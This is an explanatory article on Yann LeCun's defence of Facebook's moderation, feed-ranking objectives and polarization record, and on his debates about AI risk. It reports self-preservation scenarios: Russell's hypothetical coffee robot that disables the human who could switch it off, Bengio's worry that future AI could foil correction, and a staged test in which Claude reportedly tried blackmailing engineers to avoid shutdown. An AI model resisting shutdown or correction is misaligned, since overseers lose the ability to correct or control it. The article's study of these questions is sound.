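# Yann LeCun's defence of Facebook on content moderation, polarization and AI risk

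## LeCun's role at Facebook and his early claims, 2013 to mid-2019

Yann LeCun, a French-born computer scientist, led artificial intelligence (AI) research at Facebook from 2013 to 2025. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021. Facebook credits him on its research site with inventing the convolutional network, a design widely used for image recognition. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*.

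LeCun also defended his employer in public. He argued that AI let Facebook find and remove hate speech and misinformation at scale, that the site was not a main cause of political polarization, and that the company corrected harms from its feed once it noticed them. He drew on the same experience to argue that people can manage the long-term risks of AI, including the risk that humanity loses control of its own future. How much weight to give his word on Facebook's record depends partly on his job there and partly on how the company's systems work.

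### The lab and the product teams

LeCun announced his appointment on 9 December 2013 in a post reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013). He would direct a new laboratory with the "long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" and stay on part-time as a professor at New York University. LeCun recalled in Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab* that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had asked him to build the best AI research lab in the world. LeCun had products in mind from the beginning, and in *Facebook seeks to get smarter with big data* (Lever, 2013) he gave the ranking of news feeds and the choice of ads, but not the removal of posts, as examples of what intelligent systems could improve.

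The company kept research and products in separate groups. LeCun ran Facebook AI Research (FAIR). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built the company's ad-targeting models, ran Applied Machine Learning, the group that put AI into the site. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes software that Candela's group built so engineers with little AI experience could train a model within days. By mid-2016, more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used it and had trained over a million models with it, some for ads and some for catching forbidden posts. That December, FAIR had 75 to 80 people and the applied group about 140, according to *Facebook’s Relationship With Artificial Intelligence and Fake News* (Vanian, 2016). LeCun told reporters that the product teams chose which of his lab's advances to use.

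LeCun became Facebook's chief AI scientist in January 2018. Quartz reported that he was stepping down as head of FAIR and that a newcomer, Jérôme Pesenti, was taking over the daily running of both research and applied AI. LeCun disputed part of this, insisting in Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* that Pesenti held a new post and had not replaced him as director of FAIR. The two articles also disagree on whether LeCun remained the company's AI "evangelist". Quartz reported that he was glad to hand that work over, while the magazine listed it among the duties he kept.

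By either account, LeCun did not run moderation. The New York Times' *Facebook's A.I. Whiz Now Faces the Task of Cleaning It Up* (2019) shows that the job of cleaning up the platform belonged to the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. Fetty (2024), in *Yann LeCun Emphasizes the Promise of AI*, notes that LeCun was still not directly involved in moderation five years later. So he knew the techniques firsthand and, as an employee, had a stake in the company's reputation, but he did not write the rules or answer for the results.

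### Ranking posts and removing them

Facebook used AI in two ways that matter for LeCun's claims. One is the ranking system, also called a recommender system, which chooses the posts each user sees and their order. It grew out of advertising, where Candela's team had trained models to predict who would click on which ad. Hao writes that the feed team used the same techniques to predict who would like or share which post, then gave the likely ones more prominence. A user who likes dogs, for example, sees friends' dog pictures nearer the top. The industry refers to likes, shares, comments, clicks and time spent collectively as engagement. The ranking system's objective, the exact quantity it should maximise, changed over the years and was itself disputed.

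The other use is content moderation, which means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing, labelling or demoting them. Here the AI model is a classifier that scores how likely each post is to break a particular rule. In practice, ranking and moderation overlapped. Krishna Gade, an engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams tested each new model, whether it ranked posts or caught forbidden ones, on a small subset of users and measured its effect on engagement. The company discarded a model if it reduced engagement too much.

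In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) describe how a social network usually handles a post such as a comment calling the members of some religion vermin. They all worked at Facebook AI and drew on their experience there, but they caution that they are not describing Facebook's own system. A classifier gives the comment a score, say 0.97 out of 1, when it is posted. At Facebook, separate software then chooses the action (Meta, 2022). If the score is above a very high threshold, the software deletes the comment at once. If the score is middling, say 0.7, the software sends the comment to trained human reviewers, and the network may meanwhile place it lower in people's feeds so that fewer of them see it. The comment is removed if several reviewers agree that it breaks the rules. A comment with a low score stays up unless a user reports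 it, in which case it can go to the same reviewers. Meta puts the potentially most harmful cases at the front of their queue. Suspected false news goes to outside fact-checkers instead, and users can appeal the removal of their posts.

The results then depend on the thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 posts break a rule. A removal threshold of 0.95 might take down 40 of those 100, along with 2 innocent posts. A threshold of 0.7 might take down 80, along with 60 innocent posts. The scores of rule-breaking and innocent posts overlap, because a post that quotes a slur to condemn it can score as high as one that uses it as an insult. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

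Halevy and colleagues want the software to flag too much rather than too little, with people making the final call. But Meta warns in its own explanation that technology set too aggressively "will remove millions of non-violating posts". Managers make this choice as much as engineers do. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). With the same classifier, that means fewer wrongful removals but more rule-breaking posts left up.

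Arguments about how well content moderation works often use three measures. *Recall* is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the platform catches. *Prevalence* is the estimated share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content. The *proactive rate* is the share of posts the platform acted on that its systems found before any user reported them.

The proactive rate is easy to confuse with recall. Even Halevy and colleagues write that the proactive rate weighs what a system finds against what it misses, which describes recall. The company defines it more narrowly. Facebook (2020) gives it as a share of the hate speech "we remove", and Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) gives it as a share of the content the company acts on, so posts that nobody catches are not counted. If 100 hateful posts exist, the software finds 27 and users report another 3 that the platform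 then removes, the proactive rate is 90% and recall is 30%. The distinction matters because the proactive rate for hate speech later rose steeply, and LeCun made that rise one of his main arguments.

### From English to languages with few examples

A classifier learns from posts that people have already labelled as hateful or harmless. There are plenty of labelled posts in English, but people post in more than 100 languages, and Halevy and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a labelled collection for each. FAIR's most direct contribution to moderation in this period was a way to classify posts in languages with few labelled examples.

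Lample and Conneau presented the first version, called XLM, in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (January 2019). They cut text from many languages into one shared vocabulary of word fragments. Related languages share many fragments (more than 80% for Nepali and Hindi), and names and numerals also overlap across languages. They picked 15% of the fragments in running text, blanked out most of those, and trained a single neural network to fill in what was missing. This stage, called pretraining, needs only text, without human labels. Because the same network handles every language, it tends to represent sentences of similar meaning with similar internal patterns of numbers, whatever their language.

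Engineers then train the pretrained network further on labelled posts, for instance English posts that people have marked as hate speech or not. The network learns which internal patterns go with hate speech. When a Swahili post with much the same meaning produces a similar pattern, the network can flag it, even if nobody has labelled a Swahili example.

In November 2019, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues extended the method to 100 languages and about 2.5 terabytes of web text in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They called the model XLM-R. The text included about 300 gigabytes of English but only about 0.1 of Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia. To keep English from dominating, they sampled each language in proportion to its share of the text raised to the power of 0.3, so a language with a thousand times more text was sampled only about eight times as often.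 They then trained XLM-R to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples only in English. Its accuracy on this task was 89.1% in English and 73.9% in Swahili, compared with 50.4% in Swahili for mBERT, an earlier multilingual model.

That is a large gain, but it still leaves a gap of 15 points. One reason is that the languages share one network's limited capacity. In an experiment with a model of fixed size, average accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.7% as the number of languages grew from 7 to 100. Another reason is a shortage of text. Conneau and colleagues found that pretraining usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text in a language, and neither Oromo nor Assamese had that much.

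Hate speech is also a harder test than sentence logic because it depends on local slang, targets and events. *Cross-lingual Inductive Transfer to Detect Offensive Language* (2020) describes a detector built on XLM-R that correctly classified 78% of German posts after training on examples in five other languages and none in German. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) is less encouraging. With mBERT, scores on posts about immigrants in some cases dropped by more than 25% when the training data came from another language. XLM-R did better almost everywhere, and a version with extra training on tweets did better still. The question remains open, and *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) compares 14 languages to find the conditions under which the method works.

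By November 2020, Facebook was using both XLM and XLM-R to detect hate speech. Language coverage remained partial for years after that. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's earlier systems covered around 80 languages, and newer ones handle the languages of 98% of people online.

### What LeCun said before the new systems arrived

LeCun first had to answer for Facebook's feed in late 2016, when critics were blaming the company for false stories that had circulated before Donald Trump's election, such as one in which the Pope endorsed Trump. According to Quartz's *Facebook has the technological capability to fix fake news*, LeCun told reporters that the technology to filter such stories "either exists or can be developed", but that deploying it "isn't my department". Facebook's spokespeople quickly added that the company did not have a finished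 tool it was declining to use. According to a Reuters report carried by VOA, LeCun felt "not well-placed to determine" the trade-offs between filtering and free expression.

He sounded less sure of the technology later that week at Carnegie Mellon University. Vanian reported him as saying that the problem was "not completely solvable", although machine learning could do some of the work and prototypes existed. The two statements are compatible if the first was about partial filters. He still insisted that policy was not his area. A year later, in Xconomy's *As Facebook Fights Fake News, LeCun Sees Bigger Role for A.I*, he said that he was not an expert on fake news and was building nothing specifically to stop it. He expected people to remain part of any solution "because we need trust in the result", and thought that machines with something like common sense might be decades away.

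By spring 2018 Zuckerberg was telling American and European lawmakers that AI would eventually solve Facebook's problems with harmful content. LeCun, his chief AI scientist, was more guarded. He told a conference in Paris that May that AI was "part of the answer, but only part", Bloomberg reported in *AI ‘Part of the Answer’ to Fake News, Facebook Scientist Says*. He thought the software was fairly effective at blocking extremist videos, flagging possible hate speech and spotting fake accounts. But he said it could not reliably tell a propaganda video from a news broadcast showing the same footage, or hate speech from a civil rights group quoting it as a warning, and that it generally missed irony. On false news, he said AI was "nowhere near being able to solve that problem". He was already relaxed about faked photos and videos, though, because he expected AI to help detect them. This argument,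 that AI is the remedy for its own misuse, became much more prominent in his later statements.

LeCun was cautious about moderation, but he considered AI essential to Facebook. "If you take the deep learning out of Facebook today, Facebook's dust," he said in CNN's *Facebook's top AI scientist says it's 'dust' without artificial intelligence* (2018), referring to the many-layered neural networks behind the feed, the ads and the filters. CNN added that plenty of hateful posts still slipped through. In the same interview he dismissed the idea of machines taking over, arguing that "the desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence". His argument was about human nature and did not draw on Facebook's record.

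On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. The stream ran for at least 17 minutes, and the police apparently had to alert the company, according to CNN's *Facebook says it's policing its platform, but it didn't catch a livestream* (2019). Candela had told reporters in 2016 that flagging live video was still at the research stage. After the attack, Facebook said in a blog post, summarised by Fortune (2019), that its systems learn from many thousands of examples of what they are meant to detect.

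LeCun took up the same point in Paris that May, saying that screening live video for extreme violence was "very far from being solved". *Facebook Executive Warns AI Video Screening Still a Long Way Off*, Kahn's article for Bloomberg, reported LeCun's reasons. Real footage of people shooting other people is rare. Films offer plenty of simulated violence to train on, but a system trained that way would have trouble telling real violence from simulated violence and would block film clips that the rules allow. It would also have to learn from sound as well as pictures, and probably take account of who was posting and what they had posted lately. Pesenti added that a human reviewer would have to decide when the software had low confidence in its classification of an unfamiliar video.

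Facebook had said it could spot and block 99% of content linked to al-Qaeda. The Verge's *Using AI to screen live video of terrorism* offered a reason why that figure and LeCun's pessimism could both be right: automated systems are very good at removing material that people have already identified as unwanted, but much worse at recognising new material, such as the Christchurch video while it was live.

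## The argument over Facebook's ranking objective, from Russell in 2019 to Harari in 2023

In September 2019, four months after LeCun's warning about live video, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his Scientific American article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, addressed the fear that AI might one day seize power. It expanded on his 2018 remark to CNN that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. LeCun and Zador argued that people wrongly link the two because intelligence helped our violent primate ancestors dominate one another. As a counterexample, they cited female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They also argued that AI systems have no survival instinct, because they never went through natural selection, and that they pursue whatever goals people set for them. LeCun and Zador were more worried about AI weapons,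 lost jobs and inequality.

Facebook's feed came up in the discussion after LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, though the essay does not mention it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio replied to him, and Ben Pace compiled the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

### The coffee robot

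The first commenter, Elliot Olds, thought the essay had missed the real worry. Olds argued that, even without any instinct, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, because it could make no money while off, and would seek power, because power would help it make more. The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims is called instrumental convergence.

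Russell turned it into a small mathematical problem using a Markov decision process, a standard model that lists the situations a decision-maker can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities of what follows and the rewards. His robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

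Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee is worth 1 point and the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off. If pressing the button carries no penalty and removes that risk, the robot's expected score is 1 if it presses the button and 0.99 if it doesn't. Pressing is the best plan whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

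The result depends on the reward having no penalty for harming humans. If the robot loses 10 points for harming a human, it does better to leave the button alone. LeCun's main reply was that any competent designer would include such a penalty. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave no way of adding new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He compared Russell's argument to a warning that cars without brakes kill people, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

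LeCun also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, as people are to viruses. He claimed that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) reported these replies to a wider audience two weeks after the essay appeared.

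Zador objected to the example itself. He argued that killing people is risky for a robot that is not all-powerful, because they may retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have many other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was the best solution in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is another of the outcomes he wants to prevent. A penalty for harming people would not stop a robot from shielding its switch, so one safeguard may not be enough. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

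### Facebook as the test case

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. Engineers normally build a machine to maximise a fixed objective that they assume is right. One of his examples was social media software that selects content to maximise clicks.

LeCun replied that the problem was one of law, economics and policy, and that the remedy was a way to change objectives quickly when problems surfaced. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks "several years ago" and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before his reply, which would be around 2017. It had also limited the spread of clickbait (headlines that tempt people to click and then disappoint them) and favoured posts shared by friends over posts from publishers.

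Russell thought Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks "makes my point for me", because the company had dropped them as the wrong objective. LeCun had said only very stupid people would put a wrong objective into a super-powerful machine. Russell replied that Facebook had done so with a system that was not especially smart but reached billions of people for hours every day. He granted that the company had luckily been able to reset it. But he assumed the feed was still maximising some fixed objective, and he argued that the public could not simply switch it off because it belonged to a corporation built to maximise another one, profit.

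Russell also saw reason to expect trouble with feeds in particular, because a government can measure pollution and tax it, but it is very hard to put a price on changes to what people want and believe. Software that learns by trial and error to maximise a fixed objective will learn to manipulate its users if that raises its score. Russell wanted machines that treat their objective as uncertain and leave alone anything whose value to people is unclear.

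LeCun called the Facebook story "unremarkable". He argued that societies steer businesses and governments with incentives, contracts and laws, and must revise these as loopholes and side effects appear. Facebook had done the same, for example by removing the financial reward for clickbait. He said he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. They might also agree that there should be an easy way to teach a machine the finer points through interaction, much as parents teach children.

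He narrowed the disagreement to the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad, unmodifiable objective and enough power to be an existential threat. Such a threat could end humanity or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. LeCun thought that risk was low. "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such," he wrote. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but in his view they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone else.

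LeCun also expected machines to be much easier to correct than people or companies, since engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly. Bengio agreed this was an advantage but doubted it would last, because a future AI might foil attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that people could build an equally powerful AI to set that objective for them. Bengio pointed out that in existing methods where one network judges another, the judging network tends to be biased.

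Bengio's last point, which bears most directly on the Facebook example, was that mistakes in laws or objectives did limited, local damage when agents were weak. More powerful agents can exploit a flaw more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time and warning to react. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem and that Russell would not.

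### Harari and the feed of 2015

The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised the same example four years later in the French magazine Le Point, in *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023). He had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, and LeCun had opposed it. Harari argued that Facebook's managers had told an AI to maximise traffic and never intended it to spread hate, but that the software learned by itself that hateful and conspiratorial posts raise engagement. He also thought that changing the algorithm could not undo lasting damage, such as an election it had helped to decide.

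LeCun replied that this description "would have been accurate around 2015" but no longer was. He said engagement had been "a logical thing to maximize", but users were unhappy with the result, so Facebook had completely changed its ranking algorithm. He said it had also redesigned the feed to prevent information bubbles and make clickbait unprofitable. He added that AI was now the solution to hate speech, though that claim depends more on removing posts than on ranking them.

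Earlier in the interview he had argued that users always determine what such algorithms do, because the software adapts to their desires. That is hard to reconcile with a feed that followed users' clicks and left them unhappy. The two remarks are compatible only if clicks are a poor guide to what people want, which is close to Russell's argument.

LeCun and Harari also drew opposite lessons from how slowly governments act. LeCun recalled that Facebook had asked several democracies to define acceptable content and that only France had engaged. Harari took this as evidence that societies need years to understand a new technology, and so as a reason to slow down.

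### What replaced clicks and time spent

LeCun was right that the objective changed, and the change shows that Facebook did not care only about time spent on the site. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook. He told investors the same month that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day.

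The new objective was still a form of engagement. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal described how it worked, using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. The ranking system predicted how people would respond to each post and added up points. A like counted for 1, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare for 5, and a substantial comment for 30, with adjustments for how close the people involved were. The formula did not distinguish a warm conversation from a quarrel. Before any adjustment, a post expected to get two long, furious comments would score 60 points, while a post expected to get 40 likes would score 40.

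Facebook's researchers found that the change was rewarding outrage. They reported that misinformation and violent or toxic material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had made their messages more negative because negative ones now spread further, and one Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The Journal also reported that Facebook wanted to reverse a decline in users' comments and posts, a motive Zuckerberg had not stressed in public.

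These were internal studies and reports from interested parties, and they do not show how much the change altered users' opinions. They do support Harari's narrower claim that a feed built to raise engagement can favour angry content without anyone intending it, and they place that effect after 2018, not only around 2015.

Facebook answered that any ranking formula has side effects that people exploit, and that it had a team to find and reduce them. It also argued that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. The second argument is about whether Facebook caused polarization, not whether its formula rewarded anger.

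Facebook made further corrections, which count in LeCun's favour. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how widely it predicted they would be reshared. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages, from five times that of a like to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

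But the timing fits poorly with an argument about quick correction. The angry emoji had its fivefold weight in 2017 and still had some weight three years later, although changing the number was technically trivial. The Journal reported that staff proposed extending the 2020 fix beyond civic and health posts and that, according to an internal message, Zuckerberg was unwilling to do so if it would significantly reduce meaningful social interactions. When LeCun described the feed as a solved problem in 2019, the company's researchers were already documenting problems with the replacement. He worked separately from the feed team and may not have known.

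### Whether time spent remained a goal

Lawsuits over harm to young users, which reached trial in 2026, produced more evidence. Most of it concerns Instagram, which Meta also owns, so it cannot show directly what Facebook's ranking system maximised, but it shows how the company thought about time spent after the date when LeCun said Facebook had dropped it as an objective.

A 2015 email fits his account of the earlier period. In it, Zuckerberg listed a 12% increase in time spent as a goal for 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). In February 2026, he testified in Los Angeles that the company no longer had such goals. The plaintiff's lawyer then showed jurors a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram, with average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. In another document, Adam Mosseri, the head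 of Instagram, described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

Zuckerberg disputed that the milestones were targets. He testified that they showed what the company expected to happen if it did its job well, according to *Takeaways* by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle. He described time spent as a way to compare Instagram with competitors, and Daily Journal reports that he also called it a "proxy" for whether people found the service valuable. He denied that he had misled Congress by saying he did not set the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. "I’m not trying to maximize time spent in a given month," he told the court, according to Quartz.

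Both accounts can be partly true. Engineers may remove time spent from the formula that ranks posts while executives still forecast it, compare it with a rival's and judge products by it, which gives teams a reason to prefer changes that raise it. This evidence therefore does not contradict LeCun's statement about Facebook's ranking criterion in 2017, but it weakens the broader impression that the company had stopped pursuing users' time, at least for Instagram.

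The Los Angeles jury found in March that Meta and YouTube had harmed the plaintiff, who began using Instagram at age nine (Common Dreams, *Earthquake for Big Tech*, 2026). Meta had denied the accusations and attributed her mental health problems to a difficult childhood. The trial of a separate case brought by state governments opened in Oakland in August. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified there that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). Mosseri defended Instagram's record and objected when a lawyer dwelt on how few young people used a feature meant to encourage breaks (ABC7 San Francisco, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026).

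Meta settled the next day, so the case ended without a verdict. It agreed to pay $17 billion, put a "hard cap" on children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, and stop sending them push notifications during weekday school hours. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), the states' investigation followed newspaper reports, the first of them in the Journal in 2021. This correction therefore came five years after the first report and required a leak, a lawsuit by 29 states and a trial.

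### From the feed to long-term risk

LeCun inferred that people will correct more powerful AI the way Facebook corrected its feed. That requires someone to notice the harm, have time to act and want to.

Even Facebook, which could measure nearly everything its users did, had trouble noticing the effects of its ranking system. Its dashboards showed clicks and comments immediately, but the company learned that a political party had decided to run nastier posts only when party staff complained. A more capable system could also hide its effects from the engineers who studied it, which Facebook's ranking system had no means of doing.

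Facebook could spend three years reducing the weight of one emoji because the feed did its damage gradually and did not resist being changed. LeCun's optimism about later systems depends on similar conditions. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he was asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term and answered "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*. If he is right, there may be time to make and fix many mistakes before one could be fatal. Harari's reply in Le Point was that humanity survived the mistakes of the twentieth century only because its technology was too weak to destroy it.

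The main problem at Facebook was managers' willingness to change the feed's objective. They could change it at any time, but sometimes chose not to when the change would reduce engagement, and a known problem lasted for years. LeCun had focused instead on objectives that people cannot modify. He partly conceded the problem of willingness in 2019, when he wrote that society's efforts to correct corporations and governments occasionally fail and that this was a more immediate existential threat than AI.

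One of LeCun's premises no longer holds. He told Russell that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without reference to any objective, so they could not spontaneously depart from it. That was a fair description of most AI in 2019, but AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks on their own. Fortune (2026) reports early forms of self-preserving behaviour in experiments, including one in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down. This was a staged test, so it is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. But Russell used his coffee robot example to predict this kind of behaviour, and it would interfere with the step LeCun relied on, in which people change the system once they see a problem.

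Bengio concludes that the most trusted systems should have no goals. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts what will happen without preferring any outcome, much as the laws of physics do. It would learn from text that marks verified facts differently from claims people have made, so that users could ask for its estimate of what is true as well as what a person would say. According to Fortune, he would build more capable systems on top of this predictor and use it to oversee AI agents.

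LeCun rejected the premise in a post that a blogger reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), saying he did not think any system could do anything useful without an objective. LeCun and Bengio agree that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude, are intrinsically unsafe, but LeCun says this is because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. In his view, a model that resorts to blackmail is copying human behaviour, whereas in Bengio's it may be doing what systems that pursue outcomes tend to do. They disagree partly about the meaning of "objective", since a predictor trained to reduce its errors has an objective in one sense but no preference about what happens in the world.

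LeCun wants systems that can "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within safety guardrails that their design forces them to obey. This goes further than his position in 2019, when he relied more on changing objectives after something went wrong. Such a design, if engineers could build it, would resolve the worry about machines that resist correction, but it would not help with a badly chosen goal. Facebook's ranking system pursued the goal its engineers set in 2018, and a machine guaranteed to obey would have promoted the same angry posts unless somebody had thought to write a guardrail against them.

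## The disputes over misinformation, Myanmar and polarization, 2020 to 2022

During the COVID-19 pandemic, LeCun tweeted his concern that right-wing personalities were playing down the severity of the disease. Critics quickly replied that Facebook had profited from that kind of disinformation. LeCun made four claims in the argument that followed. Lauer set them out and attacked them in *Facebook’s ethical failures are not accidental*, published in the journal AI and Ethics in 2021.

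LeCun claimed that Facebook does not cause polarization or filter bubbles (feeds so personalised that a user rarely meets opposing views), and that most serious studies agree. He said critics were factually wrong to claim that the company profits from misinformation. He said Facebook used AI to filter out hate speech, calls to violence, bullying and the most dangerous disinformation. He argued that Facebook should not decide which political statements are true, because giving a company that power would be bad for democracy.

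Lauer replied that the problem is Facebook's business model and that better technology cannot fix it. In his account, Facebook makes money by holding people's attention, and its ranking system learns that inflammatory posts hold it best. Filters are then used to catch material that the ranking system keeps promoting. A company that made its money by supplying accurate information and diverse views would end up with very different algorithms. If Lauer is right, LeCun's points about filters and political truth do not rebut his argument. The filters could work fairly well without removing the incentive to promote inflammatory posts, and Facebook can stop rewarding angry posts without ruling on whether they are true.

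But the evidence is mixed for Lauer's claim that it is also "far more profitable to drive us apart". The extra weight on the angry emoji, for example, apparently earned the company nothing, since users were just as active without it. A better test of Lauer's argument is what managers did when a fix would have reduced engagement.

### Hao's article and LeCun's reply

That question is central to the article Hao published in MIT Technology Review on 11 March 2021. Besides the practice of discarding models that reduced engagement too much, she described several internal findings. In 2016 a company researcher, Monica Lee, reported that Facebook's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force on whether maximising engagement contributed to polarization. It found a correlation, and concluded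 that reducing polarization would also reduce engagement somewhat. Its members proposed, among other things, suggesting a wider range of groups for people to join, but acknowledged that some of their ideas were "antigrowth". Most of the proposals did not go ahead, and the task force disbanded.

A former Facebook AI researcher told Hao that "study after study" by his team had found that models built to maximise engagement increase polarization. The team tracked users' positions on various issues and saw them become more extreme over time. This is potentially the most damaging evidence in the article, but it is hard to assess because the researcher was anonymous and the studies are unpublished. Americans were also growing more polarized anyway, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on whom the team compared these users with.

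Hao's other main finding was about the Responsible AI team, which Candela had started in 2018 to study how the company's algorithms affected society. That August, Donald Trump and other Republicans accused social media companies of bias against conservatives. Three weeks after Trump tweeted about it, Zuckerberg met Candela and made bias in AI models the team's top priority. The team never received a mandate to work on how the ranking system spread misinformation.

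Under the team's guidelines, a fair misinformation detector should flag conservatives' posts more often if conservatives post more misinformation, and likewise for liberals. According to Hao, staff under Joel Kaplan, the head of global policy, instead required that a detector not affect conservatives more than liberals. Suppose 10% of one group's posts are false and 5% of the other's. A perfect detector would break the staff's rule, and engineers could comply only by making it miss false posts from the first group or flag true ones from the second. A former researcher told Hao that these staff once blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

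Facebook objected to much of this. A spokesperson said the company had built the Responsible AI team "because it was the right thing to do", not to protect growth or head off regulation. Another said many teams worked on misinformation. A spokesman for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of weakening safeguards and said newspapers had mischaracterised individual cases. He would not comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models.

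In tweets that The Next Web (2021) reproduced, LeCun told Hao that her piece was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". None of those tweets identified a specific error. MIT Technology Review did publish two corrections, neither of which affects the main findings: Kaplan had not personally used the team's fairness software, and an engineering director had joined on a different date from the one first implied.

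LeCun's complaint about intent is stronger. Hao wrote that everything Facebook does flows from Zuckerberg's "relentless desire for growth", but even a well-documented set of decisions cannot prove that one motive was behind them all. Her narrower claim, that managers repeatedly weakened or dropped fixes that threatened engagement, does not depend on there being a single motive. It also matters more in judging LeCun's view that Facebook corrects harms once it notices them.

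### Myanmar

Hao's most serious example was Myanmar, where false stories and hate speech on Facebook had helped inflame violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. LeCun replied that when the government began spreading hateful disinformation, Facebook took down the government's fake accounts and hired moderators who spoke Burmese. They could not handle all the posts, he wrote, so Facebook developed "the world's best Burmese-English translation system" to let English-speaking moderators help. It also built detectors for violent and hateful posts in Burmese. Training examples were scarce, he said, so over the previous two years Facebook had developed multilingual systems that need far fewer of them.

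He said that Facebook had acted quickly once the problem became clear, though "certainly not quickly enough to prevent some bad things from happening". The dates support his admission of delay better than his claim that the company acted quickly. Researchers and activists had been warning the company about anti-Muslim posts since at least 2014. According to a Reuters investigation published in August 2018, only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. The army's main campaign against the Rohingya began in August 2017 and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh.

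In March 2018 the head of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. In findings published on 27 August, the mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, and the company removed the army chief's account the same day. Facebook had about 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers by then. In October the New York Times reported that the army's covert campaign on Facebook had begun about five years earlier. By November the company had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers, and that month it conceded that it had done too little to stop people using the site to "foment division and incite offline violence".

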